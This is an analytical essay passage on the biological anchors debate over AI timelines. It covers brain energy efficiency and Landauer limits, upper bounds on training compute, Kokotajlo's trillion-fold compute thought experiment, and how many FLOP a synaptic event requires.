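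The remaining disagreement is over whether a steady yearly reduction in the computing required can represent the growth of knowledge. Yudkowsky calculated that Cotra's rate, a halving every two to three years, would make the methods of 2021 only about 50 times as efficient as those of 2006. If so, someone using 2006 methods and 50 times as much computing should be able to reproduce any result of 2021, which he thought was plainly false. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize in 2007, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models. Its makers had no standard way to improve predictions by using more computing to train one larger model.

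Cotra replied in the comments that her measure did not hold methods fixed in this way. She imagined a strong team in a given year with two to five years to work on a task and as much compute as it could use. The requirement is the amount of compute the team would buy under its best plan. On this definition, she thought a team could have matched the performance of GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and that of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading Go players, several years earlier with significantly more. Her definition avoids the objection that old methods cannot reproduce new results, because the team is free to invent new ones. It also makes the requirement very hard to measure, since nobody has given a team unlimited compute to see how much it would use.

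Yudkowsky expected later designs to depart from the quantities Cotra had estimated. His example was mixture-of-experts, which, if the technique matured, might let engineers train pieces of a network with fewer examples instead of training one enormous network whole. He did not expect it to succeed, but it did, and he was right that designs would change in ways a 2020 estimate did not cover. Trinity Large, which uses only a small share of its parameters on each token, performs about 0.07 FLOP per parameter in a forward pass, far below the range Cotra had taken as typical.

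### Whether computation is a special case

The 20-watt argument refutes the view that all resources are comparable between brains and machines, but Cotra needs only a reason to treat computation differently from energy. There is a fairly good one.

If engineers train the same network twice, on the same data and with the same arithmetic, but use chips that draw twice as much power the second time, they get the same model. If they instead use the same amount of energy but perform ten times as much arithmetic on more efficient chips, they can train a larger network on more data and will usually get a better model. Energy affects a model's abilities through the computation it powers, so computation is a more direct cause of those abilities than energy is.

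GPT-3 shows how far comparisons based on energy and on FLOP can diverge. A chip like the V100 performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on about 300 watts, or 3 × 10⁻¹² joules per FLOP. At that rate, GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP took about 9 × 10¹¹ joules, and more in practice, because chips do not run at full speed. A brain running at 20 watts for Cotra's billion seconds uses 2 × 10¹⁰ joules. GPT-3's training therefore used as much energy as almost 50 human lifetimes of brain activity, but only about a third of a lifetime's FLOP by Cotra's figure for the brain.

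A forecaster could correct the energy comparison for the number of joules a chip uses per operation, but would then be forecasting computation in different units. In a related reply, Karnofsky said he would take an analysis based on watts seriously if AI performance had tracked power use as it has tracked computation.

The fact that computation is closer to ability does not make it a measure of ability. In his essay *Biological Anchors*, Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will build spaceships. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and decides that a spaceship must be as big as the Moon. He takes the Moon's diameter to be 350 kilometres, which Alexander knew was about ten times too small. The largest ship in 1858 was about 200 metres long, and if ships double in length every 18 years, they reach the size of the Moon in 2052, the same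 year as Cotra's median. The scientist has a natural example, a reliable measurement and a real trend, but spaceflight depended on rockets rather than the size of ships.

Size had almost nothing to do with reaching space, so the parable applies to Cotra only if computation has equally little to do with intelligence. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who wrote the most popular comment under Yudkowsky's essay, argued that computation matters a great deal. He described AI progress as the product of computing power, human research effort and time. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the labour going into AI and its supporting software had grown by only a few. More computing power also helps researchers indirectly, by letting them run more experiments and use some algorithms that are worthwhile only when computing power is plentiful. Shulman thought forecasters should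 give computing power the most attention because it was the input that had changed most.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that the growth figures supported this. She argued that research labour determines how fast algorithms improve, so even a constant number of researchers will produce better algorithms every year, and a small increase in labour can accompany an enormous improvement in knowledge. Shulman answered that other evidence, including tests of old and new chess programs on old and new hardware, could separate the two contributions and tended to favour hardware.

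Kosoy then asked whether old methods could match new ones with any reasonable amount of extra computing. She asked, for example, whether the search technique long used in chess programs could match AlphaGo, and whether chatbots like Eliza, a 1960s program that turned users' statements into questions, could match GPT-3. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that each algorithm has a range in which more computing improves it, that returns diminish steeply beyond that range, and that new algorithms mainly extend it. On this model, computing drives progress as long as researchers keep finding the next algorithm in time.

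Kosoy found it suspicious that performance would keep the same relation to compute across very different algorithms. She also pointed out that Xu's model does not justify the neural network anchors, because the algorithms of 2020 might stop being useful well before a network reached the size of a brain.

Christiano commissioned chess experiments that show why the argument was hard to settle. He compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a modern program called Stockfish. Modern software would have let a team win in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on computing. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000, so hardware contributed more by this measure. But if the goal is to play at the level of 2015, software looks much more important, because no practical amount of computing would bring Fritz to that level.

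AGI resembles the 2015 goal more than the 1995 one, because it is beyond what 2020's algorithms had achieved. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, added that computing power could account for most past progress even if better software might change how much compute AGI requires by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

Shulman's argument rebuts the comparison with watts, since the growth of computing has plainly helped make AI more capable. It supports extrapolating from one generation of machines to the next, but it does not show that machines will reach human ability at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or at any other estimate of the brain's computation. For that, a forecaster also needs evidence that machines and brains get similar results from similar amounts of computation.

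### How close the brain is to physical limits

Yudkowsky made a second argument from energy to support his claim that engineers could in principle build a mind that needs fewer FLOP/s than a brain. In addition to other grounds, such as the slow speed and low precision of neurons, he argued that evolution had not had time to make brains efficient. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, may be close to 100 percent thermodynamically efficient after more than 1.5 billion years of evolution. Neurons are much younger, and they have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before the next spike. As a result, Yudkowsky wrote, the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit at its temperature.

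That limit comes from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit at body temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Cannell thought Yudkowsky had misapplied the principle, and *Brain Efficiency* puts the brain within about a factor of ten of the limits for a device of its size.

Cannell began by estimating that a reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt. The Landauer minimum, about 0.02 electronvolts per bit at room temperature, applies only to a switch that is wrong half the time or takes infinitely long. He then treated a synaptic event as a multiplication of moderate precision, equivalent to 8 bits. The brain represents such values by the size of a signal, and because the particles carrying the signal are noisy, 8 bits of precision requires about 100,000 of them. This is close to published estimates of how many ions cross the receiving cell's membrane in a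 typical synaptic transmission, which Cannell took as support. Yudkowsky considered the ions waste, but Cannell thought an accurate signal required them.

On these assumptions, the brain's synapses together need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell added a similar amount for sending signals along the brain's fibres, treating each nanometre of fibre as a device that uses energy for every bit passing through it. He put the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, which leaves little room for greater energy efficiency.

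*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by a critic who posts as DaemonicSigil, disputes each step of Cannell's argument. It argues that a computer can recover most of the energy that makes a bit reliable, so the laws of physics require it to lose only the Landauer minimum. Those laws don't require an analog signal either. Cannell's multiplication uses about 6,000 electronvolts, while a digital one could in principle use less than 0.32, almost 20,000 times less. Moving information also has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

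Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which lose the energy in each bit as heat, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. He doubted that reversible computers, which recover that energy, would become practical soon. With that qualification, the brain could be very far from the thermodynamic limit and still close to what conventional engineering can achieve.

Cannell's model of wiring drew objections even as a description of conventional computers. A reader impressed by his essay had announced a contest in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, which drew more than a hundred technical comments. Steven Byrnes, one of four winners, argued that the standard equations for electrical circuits are incompatible with the idea that a wire copies a bit from one nanometre to the next. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises gradually, the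 voltage along the whole wire rises with it.

Another winner, who posts as spxtr, tested the idea on a 100-metre coaxial cable. With an input of 1 watt, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry about 160 billion bits per second. It therefore loses roughly 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower bound of 10 femtojoules. Real wires on chips do use 10 to 100 femtojoules, but spxtr attributed this to engineering constraints rather than a physical minimum. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser, who judged the contest as a layman, went from being sympathetic to Cannell's view to being much more sceptical of it, and called the wiring model probably invalid.

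Physicists whom Open Philanthropy consulted for Carlsmith's work also distinguished between a highly optimised brain and one at Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert presumed that evolution had highly optimised the brain for thermodynamic efficiency because the brain uses so much energy. He also reported that physicists regard reversible computing as a non-starter, which supports Cannell's decision to set it aside. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thought the brain's computation was very unlikely to come anywhere near Landauer's limit. Both can be right, because evolution had to work with the cells available, and a brain optimised under that constraint could still be far from the limit.

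### From joules to operations

Chips can be compared with brains directly, without settling where the limit lies. Cannell estimated that a graphics chip of 2021 needed about 300 watts to match the brain's rate of operations, 30 times the brain's 10 watts. But this comparison depends on an assumed rate for the brain. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, at 20 watts, implies between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 2 × 10⁻¹² joules per event. A V100 chip then uses between 1.5 and 150 times as much energy as the brain for the same work if each event counts as one FLOP, and between 150 and 15,000 times as much if each counts as 100 FLOP. The comparison can't establish how many FLOP an event is worth, because it has to assume that number.

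Energy per operation also leaves out the energy used to move data. A synapse stores its weight where it uses it, whereas a graphics chip keeps most of a network's parameters in separate memory, about 3 centimetres away. Cannell calculated that fetching the parameters of a brain-sized network once would take almost 3,000 joules. Fetching them 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, a thousand times the power of the chip in his first comparison, though many copies of the network could share each fetch. For similar reasons, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* recommends comparing brains and computers by how fast they pass information between their parts, as well as by how fast they calculate. Two machines with the same FLOP/s can therefore use very different amounts of power and be suited to different tasks.

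Energy does limit how much the brain can compute. At the Landauer minimum, the brain's 20 watts could power about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. That is tens of thousands of times the top of Carlsmith's range in FLOP/s, though a FLOP would normally involve more than one erasure. The physicist Jared Kaplan, lead author of the scaling-law experiments that Cotra used, discussed such limits with Open Philanthropy. He compared them to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. He still found them helpful against both the view that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes and the view that matching it would require simulating its detailed biophysics.

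Below that ceiling, we can infer little about a brain's efficiency in operations from its efficiency in joules. If every ion pump in a brain used half as much energy, the brain would give off less heat but perform the same synaptic events. Adele Lopez made this point to Cannell in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, saying that the question was how much computation a mind needs, while Cannell was writing about how much energy the computation takes. Another commenter, Vaniver, applied the point to mental arithmetic. Each switch of a transistor in a calculator might use more energy than a spike, but the calculator needs so few switches that it uses less energy overall than a brain does. Cannell agreed that the efficiency of algorithms was a separate and more complicated subject.

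Yudkowsky's half-million figure describes how much heat neurons produce, and a mind that wasted no heat might still need as many FLOP as a brain. The figure therefore supports his conclusion only by analogy, as a sign that recently evolved traits are unrefined. His argument that required compute depends on knowledge does not rely on the figure.

Cannell's position, if correct, would count against Yudkowsky in a different way. Cannell argued that if brains are close to the practical limits, engineers who want efficient machines will have to build something like a brain. AGI would then use computation and data in predictable, brain-like ways, which would make brains and AGI comparable. This argument assumes that engineers face the same limits that applied to the evolution of the brain, which is cooled by blood and powered by food. By Cannell's own estimate, a brain-like computer running at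 the speed of a modern chip would draw about 10 megawatts. Inside a skull it would become hotter than the surface of the Sun, but a large data centre can supply and cool that load, so its designers can use methods that no animal could.

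## The view that brain figures set only a loose bound

Someone who accepts most of Yudkowsky's objections can still use the biological figures to set a loose bound. Karnofsky used them only to estimate the date by which he would be surprised if transformative AI had not arrived.

### What Karnofsky concedes and what he keeps

Karnofsky says Cotra's method "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute force, giving an enormous model a vast number of tries at the hardest tasks people do. He thinks they probably won't. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first, as voice recognition and translation had by 2021. Their success would attract money and data and show researchers what is holding the systems back. The systems would then take on broader work, until some combination of them, rather than the product of a single "master run", automated enough of science to transform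 the economy.

The method also treats computing power as the only obstacle. Developers also need researchers, experiments, and a way to let the AI attempt the important tasks a huge number of times, which is possible for a game like StarCraft but not for a ten-year research project. Karnofsky contrasts the method with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature and so produce a best guess. Cotra's model omits influences that people can already identify and that will almost certainly matter.

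He keeps the part about what people will be able to afford. On Cotra's projections, by 2060 someone could pay to train a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take a great deal of computation to attempt even once. Karnofsky considers this close to the largest training run anyone could need. By 2100, someone could pay for as much computation as all the animals in history have performed. Those dates also leave 40 and 80 years for solving the problems the model ignores. He drew three beliefs from this, and said which other answers he could sympathise with:

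| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Answers he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two in three | One in three to 90% |

Karnofsky derives his probabilities from how surprised he would be. He would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, and on most topics he takes mild surprise to mean a probability of 60 to 65 percent. He lowered it to 50 percent here because he thinks a person who predicts something so drastic bears a burden of proof. The biological figures influenced his answer, but he did not calculate the 50 percent from them.

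### When a large budget is an upper bound

Suppose a developer has a training procedure that produces transformative AI using B FLOP. The least computation that would do the job, M, can then be no greater than B:

M ≤ B

Nobody disputes the inequality, but it applies only to a procedure that works and that somebody can find. If Cotra's central figure is right, 10²⁴ FLOP of brain activity is enough for a newborn to become a capable adult. Knowing this does not give an engineer the design of a newborn's brain or the rules by which it learns, and without them 10²⁴ FLOP is not an upper bound on the compute the engineer would need. Apertus, the language model with 70 billion parameters, took almost seven times as much compute to train and did not transform the economy.

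The evolution figure, 10⁴¹ FLOP, is a better bound because it includes the computation used to search for a working design. Natural selection started with animals that had hardly any neurons and produced the human brain without any knowledge of how to design one. An engineer with the same amount of computation should be able to do the same without that knowledge, provided the 10⁴¹ FLOP covers all the computation that mattered, including whatever the animals' surroundings contributed.

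Yudkowsky had called the total computation used by evolution irrelevant because human researchers use computation so differently. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky said he found this hard to understand, since people can surely use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. A commenter defended Yudkowsky by comparing evolution and human research to two paths through a space of possible designs, where the length of one does not predict the length of the other. Karnofsky answered that a difference between the two processes does not refute a guess that human research will need no more computation than evolution did.

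He is right, and this is the main advantage of a bound over an estimate. A forecaster can use evolution to bound M even if the two processes are not alike, as an estimate would require, so long as she has reason to think that engineers are no worse at searching than evolution. The commenter granted that a full simulation of evolution would give an upper bound, but thought the number too large to affect any forecast. Karnofsky pointed out that even the evolution anchor implied about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI this century on Cotra's projections.

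The neural network anchors also assume that gradient descent on a brain-sized network would succeed. Epoch AI describes this route as unusually brute-force, so the date when it becomes affordable can serve as a "soft upper bound" on the date of transformative AI. The bound is soft because the route might fail. Yudkowsky thought it probably would, and expected a GPT-style network scaled up to brain size to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky did not think the exact GPT design would be enough, but he considered something close to it a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it.

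That disagreement is about machine learning, so measuring brains could not settle it. The evidence has since moved towards Karnofsky's view. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the scaling laws had mostly held by early 2026, and no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared.

The brute-force route might also fail for lack of the right training data. Under Karnofsky's reply, a commenter argued that GPT-3 was a lucky case, because people had already written the text it needed, whereas nobody knew what data would teach an AI to do transformative work. Another answered that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend a tenth as much on 2,000 professionals, at $100,000 a year each, to prepare data for five years. The first commenter replied that money seems able to buy the data for most tasks only because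 people have mostly worked on tasks where it can.

Cotra gave a 10 percent probability to requirements above the evolution anchor, meaning that none of the anchors' compute budgets would be enough even if developers had the data and training environments they needed. She thought 25 percent was defensible but did not see how anyone could defend 50 percent.

### Why there is no lower bound

A working design does not rule out a better one that uses fewer resources, just as Carlsmith's steel bridge does not show the fewest bricks needed to span the river. Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. That may be impossible, but the number of synaptic events in a brain does not show that it is. Cotra based the cut-off at 10²³ FLOP on what companies had failed to build, not on biology.

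Karnofsky accepts this limit. He says people who expect transformative AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology will find no positive argument in Cotra's report for changing their minds. His own case against early dates rests mostly on the burden of proof and the lack of strong arguments for those dates.

The first row of Karnofsky's table is therefore a different kind of claim from the other two. He could not sympathise with a probability above 50 percent for 2036, but an upper bound on compute cannot support that limit, because researchers might at any time find a method that needs less compute. His reasons were that the compute would fall short if long horizons mattered, that 15 years might be too little time to assemble the right data, and that he saw no reason to expect a new paradigm so soon. These are judgements about how hard the task is and how fast research moves, and a critic can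 reject them while accepting every biological figure in Cotra's report.

### A trillion times more compute

To use an upper bound, people need some idea of what that much compute could do, and few have any intuition about 10³⁵ FLOP. Kokotajlo tried to provide one in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), where "OOM" stands for order of magnitude. He imagines that a fairy visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory to match. DeepMind, which actually used 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, can now use 10³⁵. Kokotajlo asks how likely it is that transformative AI would then appear by the end of 2020.

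This is a concrete way of asking whether 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough with the ideas of 2020. Cotra's median was roughly 10³⁵, so her forecast implies an answer of about 50 percent. Kokotajlo described five projects that developers might try:

- "OmegaStar" is AlphaStar enlarged ten million times, to about the size of a human brain. It gets as much practice at each of 30,000 video games as AlphaStar had at StarCraft. This takes a tenth of the budget, and the rest pays for learning to predict text, images and video.
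- "Amp(GPT-7)" is a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters. Developers link many calls to it into a kind of bureaucracy that splits tasks into smaller ones, then breed the best bureaucracies for 50,000 generations.
- "Crystal Nights" repeats evolution in a virtual world. Cotra's figure for evolution is a million times the budget, so the designers must save computation. They might start with large-brained land animals and breed them for reasoning instead of waiting for intelligence to help them survive.
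- "Skunkworks" automates engineering. It generates 1,000 variations of a design such as a rocket engine, tests them in very detailed simulations, and repeats the process for 1,000 generations.
- "Neuromorph" starts from a scan of a human brain and fills in the missing details at random. A detailed model of a neuron takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, so a whole brain takes about 10¹⁷. The budget covers 100,000 rounds of 100,000 brains, each running for a simulated year, with gradient descent adjusting the setup between rounds.

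Kokotajlo answered 90 percent, and would have said 99 percent if he had not allowed for his own overconfidence. He estimated that a forecaster who said 80 percent but otherwise agreed with Cotra should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050.

Sceptics have to explain why all five projects on the list would fail. But the projects give fewer than five independent chances of success, because OmegaStar, GPT-7 and Neuromorph all rely on gradient descent. If gradient descent cannot find the right kind of program at any scale, all three will fail even with a trillion times more compute. Kokotajlo himself expected Neuromorph's first brains to produce gibberish.

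It is also unclear how much a belief about 10³⁵ FLOP should change a belief about smaller budgets. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that the requirement is 10²⁹ FLOP or less, 30 percent that it is between 10²⁹ and 10³⁵, and 50 percent that it is higher. Kokotajlo then persuades her that 10³⁵ has an 80 percent chance of being enough. If she scales up both lower ranges in proportion, her probability for 10²⁹ or less rises to 32 percent. If the five projects persuaded her only that very large budgets work, she should add all 30 points to the middle range and leave the lowest at 20 percent. The choice matters because developers will reach 10²⁹ FLOP long before 10³⁵.

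A commenter on the essay pointed out that forecasters usually imagine a technology and ask how much computation it would require, which assumes that the technology is a sensible use of that much computation. Someone who starts from the budget may notice an easier way to get the same result. A sufficient budget can therefore be far above the minimum, and Kokotajlo's projects, each designed to use up 10³⁵ FLOP, could all use far more computation than their results require.

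### Whether an overestimate can be a median

A forecaster's median is the figure they think is as likely to be too high as too low. Yudkowsky argued that an upper bound therefore cannot be a median. He said anyone could have seen in 2006 that evolution's total computation was an overestimate of what AGI would need, even without knowing that gradient descent would need less. Knowledge tends to accumulate, so someone was bound to find a method that used less compute, and he thought someone would likewise find one that used less than gradient descent on brain-sized networks.

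In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy reasonably replies that Cotra's figure is both a soft upper bound and a predictable overestimate if training a brain-sized network would work, and neither if it would not. A critic who doubts that the method works therefore cannot also complain that the figure is predictably too high. Yudkowsky's own character grants that "there's some justice to that" and restates his view as two claims. He says that the biological estimate provides very little information about when AGI will arrive and, based on his own model of AI progress, that Cotra's dates are too late.

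Cotra gave the evolution anchor's budget a 90 percent chance of being enough, as a forecaster should with a probable upper bound. She did not use her largest budgets as medians. The difficulty is with her dates, because her model gives the probability that one route to transformative AI will be affordable by a certain year. Someone may have found a cheaper route by then, so she reasoned that the true probability should be higher.

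Cotra also saw reasons to adjust the other way. In passages that Karnofsky quotes, she expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the very near term, such as 2025, because data, safety testing or regulation might cause delays even if the compute were affordable. For 2075, she expected it to understate the chance. Overall, she read the result as a "rough central estimate". *Biological Anchors* describes this as a compromise between reasons to treat the brute-force route as an upper bound and reasons to treat it as a lower bound.

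This answers the charge that Cotra overlooked the problem, but it is a weak defence of her median. The date is a central estimate only if two corrections of unknown size roughly cancel, and Cotra admitted that she was weighing many different considerations in her head. Karnofsky's "surprised if not by 2060" doesn't depend on the corrections cancelling, but his 50 percent does, since he reached it by taking a bound and discounting it for the burden of proof.

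Yudkowsky also distrusted the median of Cotra's 2020 forecast, about 2050, because it fit "Platt's law", an old observation that forecasters always place strong AI 30 years in the future. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 40 years away, while people he knew had read the same report and arrived at 15 years or less. So the report does not push everyone towards 30 years. His reply also suggests that the biological figures constrain the date only loosely, if informed readers can use them and end up at least 25 years apart.

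### The width of the range in years

From the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP to the evolution figure of 10⁴¹ is 17 orders of magnitude. To turn this into time, a forecaster needs the growth rate of effective compute, which is the computation that developers can put into a training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If it grows by a factor of g each year, then

years = orders of magnitude ÷ log₁₀ g

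Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and measurements since then put the growth at 10.7-fold. At those rates, the main gaps in this debate take the following times to cross:

| Gap | Orders of magnitude | Years at 3.6-fold | Years at 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime to evolution (10²⁴ to 10⁴¹) | 17 | 31 | 16.5 |
| AlphaStar to Kokotajlo's budget (10²³ to 10³⁵) | 12 | 22 | 12 |
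| Short-horizon to long-horizon median (10³¹ to 10³⁸) | 7 | 13 | 7 |

If compute grows faster, the same uncertainty about FLOP spans fewer years, and compute reaches the upper end of the range sooner. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, effective compute would reach 10⁴¹ around 2052 at the slower rate and around 2037 at the faster one, long before the 2100 in Karnofsky's argument. Neither rate is sure to last that long, because spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. The faster date also relies on better algorithms, and a better way to train language models does not reduce the compute needed to simulate natural selection.

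A range this wide is hard to prove wrong, and Yudkowsky objected to a similar one. In his dialogue, a character called Humbali defends Moravec by retreating to the looser claim that AGI is unlikely before supercomputers reach ten million operations per second and likely to exist by the time they reach ten quintillion. Yudkowsky's character answers that a range so wide, 12 orders of magnitude, would be more likely to contain the truth by coincidence.

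Even so, a bound that falls within the century is enough for some decisions. Karnofsky wanted to know how seriously to take the idea that this might be the most important century in history, and whether the range spans 16 years or 31 makes little difference to that question. A foundation deciding whether AI risk deserves a research field, or a government deciding whether to train specialists who will work for 40 years, could also reasonably act on such a bound.

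The range does little to help a regulator decide which training runs to inspect next year, because every run above 10²⁴ FLOP falls inside it. It also doesn't help a funder choose between a project that produces results in five years and a better one that takes twenty. That choice depends on the probability of early arrival, which an upper bound does not provide. Yudkowsky advised adopting a policy that works with two years of warning or less.

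Some people accept the bound but still plan for early dates. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply argued that the burden of proof is reversed when the question is what to do, since preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late. The person who responded agreed, and often acted as though 10 to 15 years remained, partly because he thought his work would matter most in that case. In December 2025, someone replying to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* similarly doubted that Open Philanthropy's published timelines had much effect on which technical research it funded, because people almost always prefer to act on shorter timelines, where they expect to have more influence.

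## What it takes to reproduce a synaptic event on a chip

Forecasters who state the brain's work in FLOP/s usually multiply the number of synaptic events per second by the FLOP needed to reproduce each one. At 10¹⁴ events per second, a lifetime of a billion seconds includes 10²³ events. At one FLOP per event, that is less computation than GPT-3's training used, but at a million FLOP per event it is 10²⁹ FLOP, which developers would need six to eleven more years to reach at the growth rates given above.

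### One FLOP or a hundred

Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for each synaptic event. Adding the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage takes one FLOP. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so the computer doesn't have to multiply the weight before adding it. Artificial networks need two FLOP per connection, one to multiply and one to add, because their units pass on a graded number, which neuroscientists often compare to a firing rate. But a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so the compute per spike may be less than two FLOP.

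The higher figure allows for processes that simple addition ignores. A spike's effect builds up and fades over milliseconds as channels in the receiving cell open and close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per event for this. Two experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise the effect fairly easily or leave it out. The random release of neurotransmitter probably adds little to the total, since generating random numbers takes little computation. But the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought it was an open question whether brains manipulate this randomness in more complicated ways.

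The computer also has to work out when the receiving neuron fires. The simple "integrate-and-fire" model adds up a neuron's inputs, lets the total leak away, and produces a spike when it crosses a threshold. This takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP per second of activity. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of different ions through the membrane, takes about 1.2 million. At Carlsmith's rates, a neuron receives between 100 and 10,000 synaptic events per second. Dividing the computation among those events adds 0.5 to 130 FLOP per event in the simple model and 120 to 12,000 in the detailed one. The figure is highest for neurons that receive the fewest events, because the computer updates each neuron every millisecond or less whether or not a spike has arrived.

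### Imitating one neuron

Some of the best evidence that a synaptic event takes much more compute to reproduce comes from an attempt to imitate a single cell. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, started from a detailed simulation of a large neuron in a rat's cortex. They sent random spikes to synapses all over its dendrites and recorded the simulated cell's voltage and output spikes. They then trained artificial networks to predict the output from the input, millisecond by millisecond.

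A network with a single hidden unit was enough to reproduce an integrate-and-fire neuron, but the detailed cell needed seven layers with 128 channels each. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, the seven-layer network would rate the correct one as more likely to contain the spike about 99 percent of the time. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers.

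Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse whose response depends on the local voltage. They make the effect of one synaptic event depend on which neighbouring synapses were active in the previous tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed the receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units imitated the cell equally well.

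Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, that is 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or between 2 million and 200 million FLOP per synaptic event. He took the result as a sign of possible hidden complexity but gave it limited weight. Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound because there might be a smaller one that their training had not found, and they released their data so others could look for it.

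*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller model of a neuron. This "ELM neuron" keeps a small set of memory values, each fading at its own speed, and updates them every millisecond, whereas the earlier network used a window of past input. On the same data, it predicted spikes as well as the earlier network with about 53,000 parameters instead of 10 million. A second version, which first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses on each stretch of dendrite, needed only about 8,000. This relies on knowing which synapses are neighbours, and performance fell when the researchers grouped the inputs without regard to that.

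At two FLOP per parameter per millisecond, and leaving out some smaller steps, the 8,000-parameter version uses about 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s. A brain's worth of them would use 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, roughly 1,200 times less than the earlier estimate. The simulated cell was the same in both cases, so most of the compute in the earlier estimate was due to the type of network that Beniaguev and his colleagues chose to imitate it.

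Even the lower figure is between 1,600 and 160,000 FLOP per event, well above Carlsmith's 100. But both groups tried to predict spikes to the millisecond, which may be more precision than a brain needs. Precise timing clearly matters in some places, such as the circuits barn owls use to locate sounds, but Carlsmith guessed that firing rates are enough in many others. He pointed to a simulation in which changing one spike among millions reorganised the whole network's activity within half a second. Real brains keep working despite noise that constantly shifts spike timing, which suggests that they don't depend on the exact timing of every spike.

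The size of the network needed to predict a neuron does not show how much useful work the neuron does. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed a better test, teaching a living neuron a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that matching a neuron's work takes a lot of compute. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it. Spieler and colleagues showed that one enlarged ELM model neuron can learn difficult tasks, including judging whether a path connects two dots in an image that it receives one pixel at a time. They warned against drawing conclusions about living cells, because they had used a training method that neurons are unlikely to use.

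If the higher estimate were right, it would raise the anchors by different amounts. A brain rate of 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is 1,600 times Cotra's figure and would raise the lifetime total by the same factor. Her formula for the neural network anchors also derives the number of parameters from FLOP/s, so those anchors would rise almost 600,000-fold. Beniaguev and his colleagues give a reason to doubt this larger increase. In their account, a network stands for each neuron, and learning changes only its first layer, which represents the synapses. The deeper layers describe how that kind of cell works and stay fixed. A more complicated neuron could therefore take more compute to run without giving the brain more parameters to train.

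### What dendrites and chemistry add

Human neurons may be more complicated than the rat cell in these studies. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. They found calcium-dependent electrical spikes that began in the dendrites. These spikes were tallest when the input only just reached the threshold and shrank as the input grew stronger, whereas an ordinary spike has the same height however strong the input is.

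In a computer model of such a dendrite, either of two groups of 25 synapses could trigger a full spike, but activity in both at once weakened the spike. This amounts to the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A unit that only adds its inputs and compares the total with a threshold cannot compute XOR. This limitation is a standard reason for giving artificial networks more than one layer.

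The discovery shows that simple addition misdescribes these cells, but reproducing their events still takes little compute, because a computer can perform XOR in a few FLOP. It is unclear how much the brain relies on the effect. In 20 of the 37 cells tested for this, the dendritic spikes did not trigger a spike in the cell body. According to ECN Berlin, Matthew Larkum, the senior researcher, said that almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species, or about how they behave when the whole brain is active.

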